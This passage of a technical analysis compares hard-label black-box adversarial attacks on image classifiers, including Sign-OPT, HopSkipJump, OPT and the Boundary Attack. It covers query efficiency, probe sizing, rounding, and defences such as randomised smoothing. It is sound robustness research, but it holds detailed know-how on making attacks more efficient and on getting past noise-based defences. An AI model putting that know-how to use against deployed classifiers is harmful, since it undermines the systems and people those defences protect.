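Curvature does not change this ratio much. Suppose the boundary is flat on average, but the remaining excess lies along one direction where the boundary nearly follows a sphere around the source image, with κb = 0.9. Both methods then remove only a tenth as much of the excess per query as they would on a flat boundary. Their gain depends on the slope in that direction, while most of each step goes sideways and sets the search back as much as it would on a flat boundary.

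Search overheads can widen the gap. If the random search spends ten queries locating the boundary after each accepted tilt, it averages 3.7 queries per tilt. If Sign-OPT spends 50 extra queries per batch of 200, it averages 1.25 per probe. With both overheads, Sign-OPT's advantage grows from a factor of 1.6 to about 4.7. These overheads are only illustrative, but they show that a comparison between two attacks can depend more on search overhead than on how the attacks use gradients.

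### Why estimates of the normal fade

HopSkipJump's alignment formula doesn't show how useful an estimate of the boundary normal n is close to the optimum. There, n almost coincides with the known direction θ, so recovering n adds little information. To improve θ, the attack has to estimate the small difference between the two.

When the boundary is flat, a probe's label depends on how far the probe moves along n. That distance is cos φ times its movement away from the source image plus sin φ times its movement in the useful sideways direction. At a distortion 1% above the minimum, cos φ is 0.99 and sin φ is 0.14, so the label depends mainly on whether the probe moved towards or away from the source image. Sign-OPT avoids this by keeping every probe at the same distance from the source image, so only the change in direction can affect the label.

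An estimate with alignment γ to the normal therefore has an average alignment of only γ sin φ with the direction the search should turn. Near the optimum, a round of HopSkipJump with the best fixed step removes a fraction of about γ² sin²φ of the excess. More exactly, if the boundary is flat and the random sideways errors average out, 1/tan²φ grows by γ²/(1 − γ²) per round.

The table below shows how many queries each method needs to halve the excess distance for a 32 × 32 colour image. The counts assume a flat boundary and ideal steps, and exclude queries for step searches. For OPT, they include the queries for each direction's binary search.

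| Method | From 10% to 5% above the minimum | From 1% to 0.5% above the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 3,000 | 3,300 |
| Ideal random search | 4,700 | 5,200 |
| OPT | 27,000 | 32,000 |
| HopSkipJump | 24,000 | 241,000 |

For a 224 × 224 colour image, the numbers are about 49 times larger, or 59 times for OPT.

Far from the optimum, where sin φ is close to 1, HopSkipJump makes as much progress per probe as Sign-OPT. But once the distortion is within about 66% of the minimum, the ideal random search makes more progress per probe than HopSkipJump. This happens on a perfectly flat boundary, with correct labels and no plateau. An attack that estimates gradients can make less progress than random search simply because the vector it estimates is already mostly known.

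HopSkipJump's step rule may make matters worse. In round t, the attack first tries a step equal to the distortion divided by √t, and shortens it only if the resulting image fails. On a flat boundary, this first step succeeds whenever the estimate points even slightly into the successful region, but success doesn't guarantee that the next binary search will find a smaller distortion. For example, in round 25 on a 32 × 32 colour image, with 500 probes, an alignment of about 0.32 and a distortion 1% above the minimum, the first step is about a fifth of the distortion, whereas the best step would be about 28 times shorter. The longer step would on average leave the attack 2.5% above the minimum after the next binary search.

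### Sign-OPT against HopSkipJump

The measured results partly fit this picture. In the Sign-OPT paper, Cheng and colleagues compared Sign-OPT with HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, but Sign-OPT caught up and in some cases converged to a lower distortion.

They attribute this to variance, arguing that HopSkipJump estimates its gradient from one point per probe while Sign-OPT compares two. This explanation is doubtful when the search is exactly on the boundary, because S is zero there and a probe's label already shows whether S rose or fell. Both methods then add up signed random vectors. The factor sin φ explains the late difference more directly, although the experiment did not distinguish between the two explanations.

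Ma and colleagues report a larger comparison on 1,000 ImageNet images. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), HopSkipJump had the lower mean distortion after 1,000 queries, 37.8 against 51.1 for Sign-OPT. Sign-OPT had the lower mean after 5,000 queries, 8.6 against 9.0, and after 10,000, 4.6 against 5.6. On all eight networks they tested, Sign-OPT's mean after 10,000 queries was lower, by 7% to 46%.

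HopSkipJump's early lead may have little to do with its estimator. In an untargeted attack, Sign-OPT measures the ray distance in 100 random directions before its first step, which uses part of a small query budget. In targeted attacks, where Ma and colleagues gave every method the same starting image, Sign-OPT was already ahead on the vision transformer after 1,000 queries, with 55.9 against HopSkipJump's 61.5.

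### HopSkipJump against random search

HopSkipJump's advantage over the Boundary Attack is much larger than 1.6. Chen and colleagues report the following median distortions for attacks on residual networks, using 100 ImageNet images and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

| Task | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
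| | OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, targeted | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | OPT | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | OPT | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | Boundary Attack | 7.83 | 5.91 | 0.59 |
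| | OPT | 8.21 | 4.76 | 1.06 |
| | HopSkipJump | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |

In all four tasks, HopSkipJump had a lower distortion after 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack had after 20,000, so it was more than four times as efficient. The figure of 1.6 is a ratio of query counts, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with a ratio of distortions. Far from the optimum of a flat boundary, the distortion is proportional to one over the square root of the number of queries, so an efficiency advantage of 1.6 would lower the distortion by a factor of only about 1.25. In the untargeted ImageNet attack, the measured factor after 20,000 queries was 3.2.

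Chen and colleagues say the Boundary Attack is inefficient partly because it discards failures. On a flat boundary, though, this accounts only for the factor of 1.6, since the ideal random search discards them too. The rest of the inefficiency must come from other differences between the attacks.

Brendel and colleagues tune the Boundary Attack's sideways step towards a success rate just under one half, but the ideal rate is about 27%. A search that held the rate at 45% would make only 42% as much progress as the ideal one, because its steps would be too short. The Boundary Attack also tests each sideways step and each inward step separately, and an inward step of preset length may miss much of the available improvement. HopSkipJump instead runs a binary search to the boundary in every round.

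The Boundary Attack also starts slowly. On ImageNet, its median untargeted distortion fell by only 13% between 1,000 and 5,000 queries, and then by 92% between 5,000 and 20,000. The ideal random search has the right step size from its first query, whereas the Boundary Attack must find two step sizes by trial. The delay suggests that this adjustment uses up much of a small query budget.

A better-tuned random search comes much closer. Ma and colleagues included the Evolutionary attack, a (1+1) strategy that also learns how strongly to vary each dimension. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks, it had a lower mean distortion than HopSkipJump on three of the eight ImageNet networks. Its distortion was higher than Sign-OPT's on all eight, but on six of them it was only 1.14 to 1.23 times as high, close to the factor of 1.25 from the flat calculation. On the other two, both vision transformers,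 the factors were 1.47 and 1.59. The agreement on the six networks is partly luck, since the Evolutionary attack adapts its sampling and neither attack takes ideal steps.

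## When an estimated gradient becomes a random direction

The alignment formulas in the previous section assume that each label correctly shows whether a probe went in a useful direction. If the labels stop depending on the probe's direction, the signed sum of the probes is a random vector. This can happen because the probes are too long, the attack hasn't located the boundary precisely enough, the margin function is too flat, or the classifier rounds its input or gives random answers.

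### Probes that are too long

Sign-OPT tilts the search direction θ by a small random vector of length ε and checks whether the ray gets shorter. On a flat boundary, only the part of the tilt that points towards the boundary normal n shortens the ray. Almost all of a random tilt goes sideways, and by Pythagoras this lengthens the ray from g to g√(1 + ε²), or by about gε²/2. The useful part of the tilt is about εz/√d, where z has a standard normal distribution, and it shortens the ray by about εgz·tan φ/√d. The tilted ray is therefore shorter only if

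z > ε√d / (2 tan φ).

As the search nears the minimum, tan φ goes to zero but the sideways penalty stays the same, so fewer probes yield an improvement. The labels become one-sided and therefore less informative. If τ is the right-hand side of the inequality, the average alignment is exp(−τ²/2) times the ideal value from the previous section. The table shows the effect for ε = 0.001 and a 224 × 224 colour image.

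| Angle φ | Distortion above the minimum | Probes that report a shorter ray | Share of ideal alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 41% | 42% | 98% |
| 11° | 1.9% | 16% | 61% |
| 6° | 0.55% | 3.2% | 18% |
| 3° | 0.14% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

At 3°, all 200 probes return the same label 98% of the time. The attack then sums 200 random vectors with equal signs, and the sum contains almost no information about n. But the distortion is already within 0.2% of the minimum, so on a flat boundary this effect can't explain why a search stalls at high distortion. With smaller images, the effect appears even later. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the share of improving probes falls to 16% only when the angle is 1.6° and the distortion is 0.04% above the minimum.

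In this case, gradient estimation on a plateau is less effective than random search, although Vo and colleagues describe the two as equally effective. Sign-OPT uses 200 queries to obtain one random direction, while a random search uses them to test 200 directions and keeps any that shortens the ray. With tilts of length ε, the random search would almost never succeed either, but a well-designed search shortens its tilts after repeated failures.

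The fixed probe size therefore causes the problem. At 3°, a probe one tenth as long would show an improvement 36% of the time. Subtracting the average label, as HopSkipJump does, would also help, raising the share of ideal alignment at 6° from 18% to 51%. Cheng and colleagues' convergence theorem for Sign-OPT assumes a probe size of order 1/(dT), where T is the number of rounds. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 100 rounds, that is about 7 × 10⁻⁸ before any constant factor. Probes that short avoid the sideways penalty, but they require an extremely precise measurement of the distance to the boundary.

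### Locating the boundary precisely enough

A probe typically changes the ray distance by εg·tan φ/√d. For ε = 0.001 and a 224 × 224 colour image, the change is 2.6 millionths of the distance at φ = 45° and 0.14 millionths at φ = 3°. A binary search that starts from an interval 1% wide needs 12 queries to reach the required precision at 45° and 17 at 3°.

Stopping the binary search too early can ruin the gradient estimate even far from the minimum. The routine that Cheng and colleagues wrote for OPT, and later reused in Sign-OPT, returns the successful end of its last interval, so the distance it reports is slightly too long. Sign-OPT then tests every probe slightly too far out. If the distance is too long by one part in 100,000 at an angle of 45°, where the distortion is still 41% above the minimum, more than 99.9% of the probes succeed. All 200 labels then agree 98% of the time, and when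 they do, the estimate is a random direction. On a flat boundary, an overlong probe cannot cause this at high distortion.

Shortening the probes reduces the sideways cost but increases the precision required. Let η be the error in the distance. If each effect may shift the threshold on z by at most 1, then ε must be at least (η/g)√d/tan φ and at most 2 tan φ/√d. A suitable ε exists only if

η/g ≤ 2 tan²φ / d.

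Near the minimum, the remaining excess is about tan²φ/2 of the distance. The attack must therefore locate the boundary to within 4/d of the excess, or about 1/38,000 of it for a 224 × 224 colour image. If the attack stores the distance as a 32-bit floating-point number, rounding introduces a relative error of up to 6 parts in 100 million. This error is too large only when the excess is below about 0.2% of the distance.

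OPT's convergence theorem (Theorem 1) has a similar requirement. In it, ρ is the gradient length that the search is meant to reach, β is OPT's probe size, and L is the maximum rate at which the gradient of g can change. The theorem requires β to be at most of order ρ/(dL) and the error in each distance to be of order βρ². Together these limit the error to order ρ³/(dL), so reaching a gradient one tenth as long requires distances 1,000 times as precise. This takes only 10 more queries per distance, as long as the arithmetic can represent such small differences.

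With ρ = 0.1, L = 1 and a 224 × 224 colour image, and ignoring constant factors, the theorem requires β below about 7 × 10⁻⁷ and distances accurate to about 7 × 10⁻⁹. OPT uses β = 0.005, about 7,500 times that limit on β.

The printed proof also has a gap near the end, where it assumes that the average gradient length is at most ρ². For small ρ, this is stronger than the conclusion. A direct bound avoids this step. If each distance is wrong by at most η, the average estimate changes by at most about 1.6η/β. With η = βρ², this bound is about 1.6ρ², which is small compared with ρ when ρ is small. The same bound suggests that an error of order βρ would be acceptable if the constant is small. The permitted error would then be of order ρ²/(dL), which agrees with the tan²φ/d rule for a flat boundary.

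### What a spherical boundary returns

If the boundary is a sphere centred on the source image, g is the same in every direction, so its true gradient is zero. The three attacks behave differently in this case.

OPT subtracts two distances that should be equal, so only their binary-search errors remain. It then divides the difference by 0.005, which multiplies the error by 200. If the sphere has radius 10 and the binary search stops at an interval of 0.001, a single probe can produce a slope of up to 0.2. The estimate may therefore look like a usable gradient even though it is entirely search error.

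Sign-OPT tests its probes slightly too far along each ray, so every probe succeeds and is counted as a direction in which the decision boundary is closer. The sum of the signed probes is then a random vector, and the line search that follows finds no real improvement.

HopSkipJump's labels remain informative because S still rises across the boundary. Its estimate of the normal is as good as on any other boundary, but the normal coincides with the known direction θ. The attack therefore steps outwards along θ, and the binary search brings it back to the same distance.

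A slightly off-centre sphere is more troublesome, because the attack can still reduce the distortion. If the sphere has a radius of 0.63, as in the earlier circle example, but in the 3,072 dimensions of a 32 × 32 colour image, and the source image is 0.03 from the centre, the distortion in a direction perpendicular to the best one is 5% above the minimum. The angle φ is only 2.7°, which would leave an excess of 0.1% on a flat boundary. A probe with ε = 0.001 typically changes the distance by less than one part in a million, so a binary search precise enough for a flat boundary at 45° is about 20 times too coarse here. Moving the source image towards the centre reduces the slope and the curvature of g together, so the curvature isn't the obstacle.

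If only part of the boundary follows a sphere, the possible gain can be much larger than 5%, and Sign-OPT's gradient estimate could be random while the distortion is still high.

### A weak margin gradient

A small ∇S could in principle spoil HopSkipJump's estimate, because it weakens the guarantee from Theorem 2 of the HopSkipJump paper. The theorem's bound is 1 − (9/8)(L · distortion/‖∇S‖)², where L again limits how fast the gradient of S can change. If ‖∇S‖/L is 1, the bound is 0.72 at a distortion of 0.5 and 0.99 at 0.1. If the gradient is ten times weaker and L is the same, the bound is negative even at a distortion of 0.1 and guarantees nothing.

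The estimate can still work without the guarantee. The curvature of S can reverse a probe's label only when the probe runs almost parallel to the boundary. For a 224 × 224 colour image, at most about 0.1% of probes are close enough to parallel for this to happen at the point where the bound reaches zero. The bound is so low because it covers the worst case, in which all the affected probes push the estimate in the same direction.

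A more common reason for uninformative labels is that the current point is too far from the boundary. If it lies at a distance h on the successful side, a probe fails only when a standard normal variable exceeds about h√d/δ, where δ is the probe radius. Chen and colleagues chose the binary-search tolerance and the probe radius together to keep this ratio at or below about 1, so at least 16% of probes fail. If the point were far enough away to make the ratio 3, there would be an 87% chance that all 100 probes in a batch succeed. A weak margin gradient doesn't change this, because the binary search controls the distance to the boundary, not the value of S.

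When all the labels agree, each one equals the average label, so HopSkipJump's correction reduces the estimate to the zero vector. This vector has no direction, so the attack can't scale it to unit length. *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) reports that HopSkipJump sometimes crashed for this reason when attacking a classifier whose answers were random.

An implementation can avoid the crash by using the uncorrected sum instead, but the resulting direction is random. With HopSkipJump's step rule, a random step in round 25 that keeps the right label would increase the distortion by about 2% on a flat boundary.

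Chen and colleagues measured how the probe radius affects the estimated gradient's alignment with the true gradient. They attacked a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, measured alignment at six stages between rounds 10 and 60, and varied the radius from 0.01 to 100 times their proposed value. The proposed value gave the highest average alignment. Subtracting the average label helped most at badly chosen radii, where the labels were most lopsided. The appendix for this test gives the proposed radius as ten times the value in the main text, so the best radius may be larger than the main text's formula gives.

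Chen and colleagues' tests on unusual classifiers suggest that a weak margin gradient is rarely a serious obstacle. Defensive distillation trains a second network to reproduce the output probabilities of a first, which leaves some white-box attacks without a useful gradient. They found that distillation had little effect on HopSkipJump's query efficiency. On a distilled MNIST network, the attack brought 91% of images within a distortion of 3.0 after 2,000 queries.

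A decision-tree model's scores are piecewise constant, so their gradient is zero except at jumps, where it is undefined. OPT can still attack such a model because it needs only the position of the decision boundary, which exists even when the scores have no slope. When Cheng and colleagues used OPT on a tree model trained on MNIST, the attack reached an average distortion of 0.61 after about 5,100 queries and 0.55 after about 32,000.

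A weak gradient can still spoil the estimate through rounding errors in the scores. Near a score of 10, adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers are about 10⁻⁶ apart. At a distortion of 10 on a 224 × 224 colour image, a typical HopSkipJump probe moves only 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ along the boundary normal. S must therefore rise by at least about 6 per unit of distance for the probe to change the score by more than the floating-point spacing. At a distortion of 1, S would have to rise ten times as steeply. If S rises more slowly than required, rounding errors determine many of the labels. A probe radius ten times larger would make the required slope ten times smaller.

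### Images with 256 levels per colour

The calculations so far treat pixel values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), which introduced a widely used white-box attack, describes the usual approach of optimising over continuous values and rounding at the end. The paper notes that rounding can't be ignored when the changes to the image are very small, and corrects for it with a greedy search over whole-number images.

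Rounding shifts each value by up to half a level, which adds up to a distance of about 0.44 for a 224 × 224 colour image and 0.06 for a 32 × 32 one. In both cases, that is about half HopSkipJump's median distortion in untargeted attacks after 20,000 queries. Very small perturbations can disappear entirely. If a distortion of 0.3 is spread over a 224 × 224 colour image like Gaussian noise, only about 1% of the values change by more than half a level, and rounding restores the rest to their original values.

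*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) tested 20 published attacks for this problem and found that it affected 14 of them. In the worst cases, the success rate fell from 100% to 10%.

Probes are far smaller than the perturbation itself. At a distortion of 10 on a 224 × 224 colour image, a HopSkipJump probe changes each value by about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, while the step between adjacent levels is 1/255, or 0.0039, which is about 23,000 times larger. If the values are spread evenly between levels, an average probe changes only five of the 150,528 values after rounding. Only values almost exactly halfway between two levels can change, so the labels contain no information about the rest. At a distortion of 1, most probes change nothing. A Sign-OPT probe with ε = 0.001 is much longer and would change about 790 values at a distortion of 10.

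An attack that rounds only at the end also uses its queries on images that it could never submit as ordinary files. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for classifier robustness, compared rounding at the end with rounding after every iteration, and the latter gave better results for black-box attacks. For white-box attacks, the benchmark rounded only at the end. This makes sense because a black-box attack that rounds every iteration receives labels for the images it will actually use.

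Even extreme rounding doesn't necessarily defeat HopSkipJump. Chen and colleagues attacked a tree-based MNIST classifier that first turned every pixel black or white, using a threshold of 0.5. More than 91% of the pixels had to change by at least 0.4 to have any effect. HopSkipJump still reached a median distortion of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was at 5 after 25,000. This may be because the boundary of such a classifier consists of flat pieces, each perpendicular to a single pixel's axis. Binary search places the image on one of these pieces, and the attack can then use probes to find which way to move that pixel.

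Many systems also crop, resize or compress an image before classifying it. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found that a single such step made leading query-based attacks up to seven times less effective. They explain that most of these steps discard some changes to the input.

If a system shrinks a 1024 × 1024 image to 224 × 224 by averaging pixels, the boundary normal lies within a space of 150,528 dimensions, but an attack that probes at full resolution spreads its probes over 3.1 million. By the alignment formula, it needs about 21 times as many probes as an attack confined to the smaller space to reach the same alignment. Sitawarin and colleagues also showed that an attacker who knows the preprocessing can avoid much of this inefficiency.

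Rounding inside the network can have a similar effect. *David and Goliath* (2024) examined quantised networks, which use low-precision numbers to run on small devices. A small perturbation may leave every rounded value unchanged, so the estimated gradient is zero. A slightly larger one may push values into the next rounding interval and make the estimate far too large. Black-box attacks left the networks with similar accuracy at every level of precision, but the distortions the attacks needed differed.

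### Classifiers with random answers

Random label errors do less damage to a gradient estimate than one might expect. If noise reverses a fraction ν of the labels, it multiplies the average alignment by 1 − 2ν. Reversing 5% of the labels therefore lowers the alignment by a tenth, which an attack can recover with 23% more probes.

HopSkipJump nevertheless performs much worse with 5% noise. *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) reports that HopSkipJump's median distortion on MNIST, divided by √d, rose from 0.006 to 0.022 when the classifier replaced 5% of its labels at random, and to 0.036 at 10%. Sending each query three times and taking the majority label reduced these figures to 0.007 and 0.013, but used about three times as many queries.

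Binary search is the weak point. HopSkipJump's binary search takes about 15 queries for an MNIST image, and with 5% noise, at least one of the labels is wrong 54% of the time. An early error can send the search to the wrong half of the line, and it cannot go back. The probes that follow may then all lie on the same side of the boundary.

Chen and colleagues encountered this problem when they used HopSkipJump to attack a region-based classifier, which classifies many random points around the input and returns the majority label. The attack became unstable because its binary search could not locate the boundary reliably. They raised the search tolerance to 0.01, about 220 times the usual value for an MNIST image. The attack then converged only slightly more slowly than on an ordinary network, and with 10,000 to 50,000 queries it performed about as well as a white-box attack designed for this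 defence.

Randomised smoothing works in a similar way, adding Gaussian noise to several copies of the image and taking a majority vote of the predicted labels. Maho and colleagues used it to defend a 50-layer ImageNet network against HopSkipJump and two other hard-label attacks, SurFree and RayS, each with up to 2,000 queries per image. Voting over fewer copies gave better protection because it made the labels near the boundary more random. Increasing the noise from 0.05 to 0.15 per colour value gave little extra protection but increased the accuracy loss from 3% to 12%.

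They also traced most of the damage to binary search. Estimates of the boundary normal with and without smoothing agreed closely when the probes were larger than the defender's noise, but HopSkipJump's standard probes are far smaller. At a distortion of 10, a typical probe moves 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ along the normal, while noise of 0.05 per colour value moves each copy by about 0.05 in that direction, nearly 300,000 times as far. Even if the starting point is exactly on the boundary, the noise determines almost every label and the estimate is close to random.

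Smoothing hindered RayS least. RayS doesn't estimate gradients, and its convergence doesn't depend on placing a point exactly on the boundary. SurFree doesn't estimate gradients either, but it relies on a smooth boundary, and smoothing hindered it more.

Noise can also defeat attacks based on random search. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) tested noise in the input and in the hidden layers against SignFlip, a hard-label attack that randomly reverses the signs of pixel changes. On CIFAR-10, input noise raised a 50-layer network's accuracy under attack from 20.5% to 85.5%, and a second network's from 6.4% to 86.0%. Accuracy on unaltered images fell by about three to four percentage points.

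Their analysis also indicates why noise hurts more late in a search. When an attack tests whether a new ray is shorter than the best one so far, the result depends on the noise plus the product of the margin's slope and the difference between the two distances. Near a minimum these differences are small, so even weak noise can reverse the result. A flat margin function makes this worse because the same noise in the scores corresponds to a larger distance. This affects both random search and gradient estimation.

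*PredCoin* (2021) directly targets gradient estimation. It uses a second neural network to detect probes, and reverses the label of each detected probe with probability one half. The factor 1 − 2ν is then zero, so the average estimate is zero and additional probes don't help. But the second network has to be very accurate, since mistaking an ordinary query for a probe can give the user a wrong answer.

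An attack designed for noisy answers can overcome most random defences by using more queries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues replaced HopSkipJump's binary search with one that estimates the noise as it runs, and widened the probes to about 1,700 times the standard radius for a 32 × 32 colour image. They tested the attack on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against random input noise, random cropping and resizing, and dropout, which switches off random units in the network. It made about as much progress per round as HopSkipJump makes on a classifier without noise. They concluded that these defences add almost no robustness, although a single attack could need a million queries at high noise levels.

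Several defences act only on the scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) changes the reported probabilities so that a gradient estimated from them points in the wrong direction, but leaves the top label unchanged. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the scores by a random factor, which also preserves the top label if the factor is positive. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) also targets score-based attacks.

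A defence that never changes the top label can't affect a hard-label search, because the attacker receives the same answers. Nguyen and colleagues tested an earlier defence of this type, which alters the scores but not the label. Under the SignFlip attack, the accuracy of the 50-layer network was 20.4% with this defence and 20.5% without it.

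## Evidence from searches that stall at high distortion

Most of the effects described so far slow a search that is already close to its minimum. Vo and colleagues also observed searches that stall much earlier, at several times the distortion the same attack usually reaches. They attribute these stalls to small gradients, but other explanations fit as well.

### The hard cases

Vo and colleagues attacked all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, 1,000 from each of ten classes, towards each of the other nine classes, giving 90,000 pairs of source and starting images. The classifier was a small network with four convolutional layers. They gave the Boundary Attack, Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump 50,000 queries each per pair, and counted a pair as a hard case for an attack if the distortion was still at least 0.9. They say earlier papers had reported distortions below 0.3 for HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT after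 only 10,000 queries. Even a distortion of 0.9 looks small to the eye, at about 4 levels out of 255 per colour value.

Hard cases were more common for some pairs of classes than for others. In one example, a car was hard to turn into a dog but not into a bird. Many earlier evaluations would have missed this pattern because they attacked each class only towards the next one in the list, which covers 10 of the 90 possible class pairs. But each of the 90,000 attacks used a single starting image, so the counts partly reflect the choice of that image.

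For the car and the dog, Vo and colleagues doubled the budget to 100,000 queries, but the gradient-estimating attacks still found no adversarial image closer to the source. On 400 pairs that were hard for both Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, the two attacks appeared to stop making progress after about 10,000 queries.

They also ran the attacks on class-balanced samples of 900 CIFAR-10 pairs and 1,000 ImageNet pairs. The table gives the distortion after 25,000 and 50,000 queries.

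| Images | Attack | Mean, 25,000 | Mean, 50,000 | Median, 25,000 | Median, 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Boundary Attack | 0.674 | 0.399 | 0.499 | 0.319 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.507 | 0.460 | 0.296 | 0.273 |
| | Sign-OPT | 0.526 | 0.420 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| ImageNet | Boundary Attack | 31.80 | 23.73 | 32.88 | 20.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 11.91 | 7.09 | 10.87 | 4.87 |
| | Sign-OPT | 14.21 | 7.79 | 9.81 | 5.87 |

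On CIFAR-10, the mean distortions for HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT are more than 50% above the medians, because a minority of runs ended at very high distortion. The Boundary Attack, which doesn't estimate gradients, had the highest median after 50,000 queries but the lowest mean. This gives some support to the idea that gradient estimation loses its advantage in difficult cases, but doesn't show why.

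Some of Sign-OPT's worst runs on CIFAR-10 must still have been improving, however, because its mean distortion fell by 20% between 25,000 and 50,000 queries while its median fell by only 7%.

### Ten starting images for each source

To test how much the starting image matters, Vo and colleagues took 100 pairs that were hard for the Boundary Attack and 100 that were hard for the other two attacks. They replaced each starting image with ten randomly chosen ones and ran each attack for 50,000 queries from each replacement. For many sources, the final distortion varied widely between starting images, though it varied much less on pairs that had not been hard.

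A good starting image for one attack can be a poor one for another. In one example, the attacker wanted an image of a car classified as a dog. The Boundary Attack did better from one of two dog images, while Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump did better from the other. An attacker therefore can't simply rank starting images in advance, and Vo and colleagues knew of no reliable way to choose one.

When two starting images lead to different distortions for the same source image and target class, the run with the higher distortion has missed a closer adversarial image. This rules out the simplest explanation for those stalls, that the target class is just far from the source image. The same argument applies to the many hard cases that RamBoAttack resolved.

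Untargeted attacks behave differently from targeted ones. Brendel and colleagues found the untargeted Boundary Attack "very stable against the choice of the initial point". Vo and colleagues report that, in untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10, RamBoAttack got about 97% of images below a distortion of 0.5 within 25,000 queries, and that Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump performed comparably. Targeted and untargeted attacks search in the same number of dimensions and estimate gradients in the same way, but they have to reach different regions. This suggests that the shape of the target region causes many of the hard cases.

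### A two-dimensional boundary with two valleys

Vo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that has only two inputs, z1 and z2. Its decision boundary is the curve

z2 = (z1 − 2)(z1 − 1)²(z1 + 1)³.

Points above the curve belong to the target class and points below it to the source class. They ran each attack 100,000 times from the same starting point with different random seeds. The Boundary Attack and Sign-OPT never reached the closest point on the curve, and HopSkipJump reached it in 2.5% of runs. (RamBoAttack always ended at or near it.)

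The slope of the curve is

(z1 − 1)(z1 + 1)²(6z1² − 11z1 + 1),

so the curve is level at four places: z1 = −1, 0.10, 1 and 1.74. Two of these are the bottoms of valleys, at heights of −2.05 and −2.93. Between the valleys is a peak at z1 = 1, where the height is 0. At z1 = −1 the curve levels off into a shelf before it descends again. Only the shelf looks like a plateau, since the height changes by just 0.024 between z1 = −1.1 and z1 = −0.9.

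Whether a level stretch stops a search depends on where the source is. If the source is at (1, −4), the distance to the curve has two local minima, 2.14 in the left valley and 1.30 in the right. A search moving along the curve from one to the other has to cross the peak, where the distance is 4.

The shelf does not obstruct the search for this source. At z1 = −1, the distance is 4.47, the angle φ is 27° and the gradient of the ray distance g is 2.2, so the search has a clear slope to follow. But this slope leads into the left valley, which contains the worse of the two minima, and a search with exact gradients would go there too.

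Around that minimum, the target region bulges sharply towards the source, which makes the gradient of g nearly 19 times as large as it would be for a flat boundary at the same small angle from the minimum. The gradient is zero at the minimum itself, as at any smooth minimum. In this example the gradient vanishes because the search has reached a local minimum, whereas Vo and colleagues conjecture that small gradients lead the search to one.

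They say that the estimated gradient in their runs was noisy and that the attacks moved along the boundary in the wrong direction. But noise isn't needed to explain the result and may even have helped. HopSkipJump's first step can be as long as the current distortion, so occasional jumps over the peak could plausibly explain its 2.5%.

The percentages are also weak evidence of how often attacks fail on real classifiers, because they all come from one starting point. Vo and colleagues note that a different starting point can lead all three attacks to the closest point.

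A two-dimensional example also understates noise and overstates how common local minima are. The average absolute cosine between a random probe and the gradient is 0.64 in two dimensions but only 0.014 for a 32 × 32 colour image, so the example can't reproduce the poor alignment of real attacks. In two dimensions the boundary is a curve, and a search along it is trapped wherever the distance increases both to the left and to the right. The boundary for a 32 × 32 colour image has 3,071 dimensions, and a point is a local minimum only if the distance increases along all of them. The example proves that a local minimum can stop these attacks without a plateau, but not that this is what stops them on CIFAR-10.

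### What the study measured

Vo and colleagues inferred that gradients were small because distortion had stopped falling. Their appendices don't include measurements of gradient length, the angle φ, or how closely an estimated gradient aligned with the true one. They could have measured all three, since they had full access to the networks and ran a white-box attack on some of them.

RamBoAttack also detects stalls indirectly. When it uses HopSkipJump on ImageNet, it treats the search as stuck at a local minimum once the distortion falls by less than 1 over 2,000 queries. On the balanced ImageNet sample, HopSkipJump's mean distortion fell by 4.82 between 25,000 and 50,000 queries, or about 0.39 per 2,000. The rule would therefore count an average run as stuck during this period, even though its distortion fell by 40%. This may be a sensible point to try another method, but the rule doesn't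 show that the search has reached a local minimum.

### Telling the causes apart

A search can stall because it has reached a local minimum, is on a plateau, or is still converging very slowly. The distortion curve may look much the same in all three cases. A researcher with white-box access can tell them apart by computing the true gradient of the margin function S at the point where the search stalled, which gives the angle φ. The researcher can then compare the attack's gradient estimate with the true gradient of g, and tilt the search direction by a few degrees and restart to see whether the result changes.

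| Cause | Angle φ | Alignment of Sign-OPT's estimate, 32 × 32 image | After a small tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local minimum | Near zero | Low at the minimum, normal a few degrees away | The search returns to the same image |
| Plateau | Usually near zero over a wide range of directions | Near zero across the whole range | The search stays in the new direction, at about the same distance |
| Slow convergence | Well above zero | About 0.20 with 200 probes | The distortion keeps falling slowly |

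The angle φ isn't decisive by itself. In a network whose boundary consists of flat facets, the closest point may be a corner where several facets meet, and φ can be well above zero on each of them. The limits on pixel values can also stop a search at a nonzero angle, if the only moves that reduce the distortion would make a pixel darker than black or brighter than white. Continuing from the stalled image with a white-box search that respects those limits would detect either situation, because it would also find no nearby improvement.

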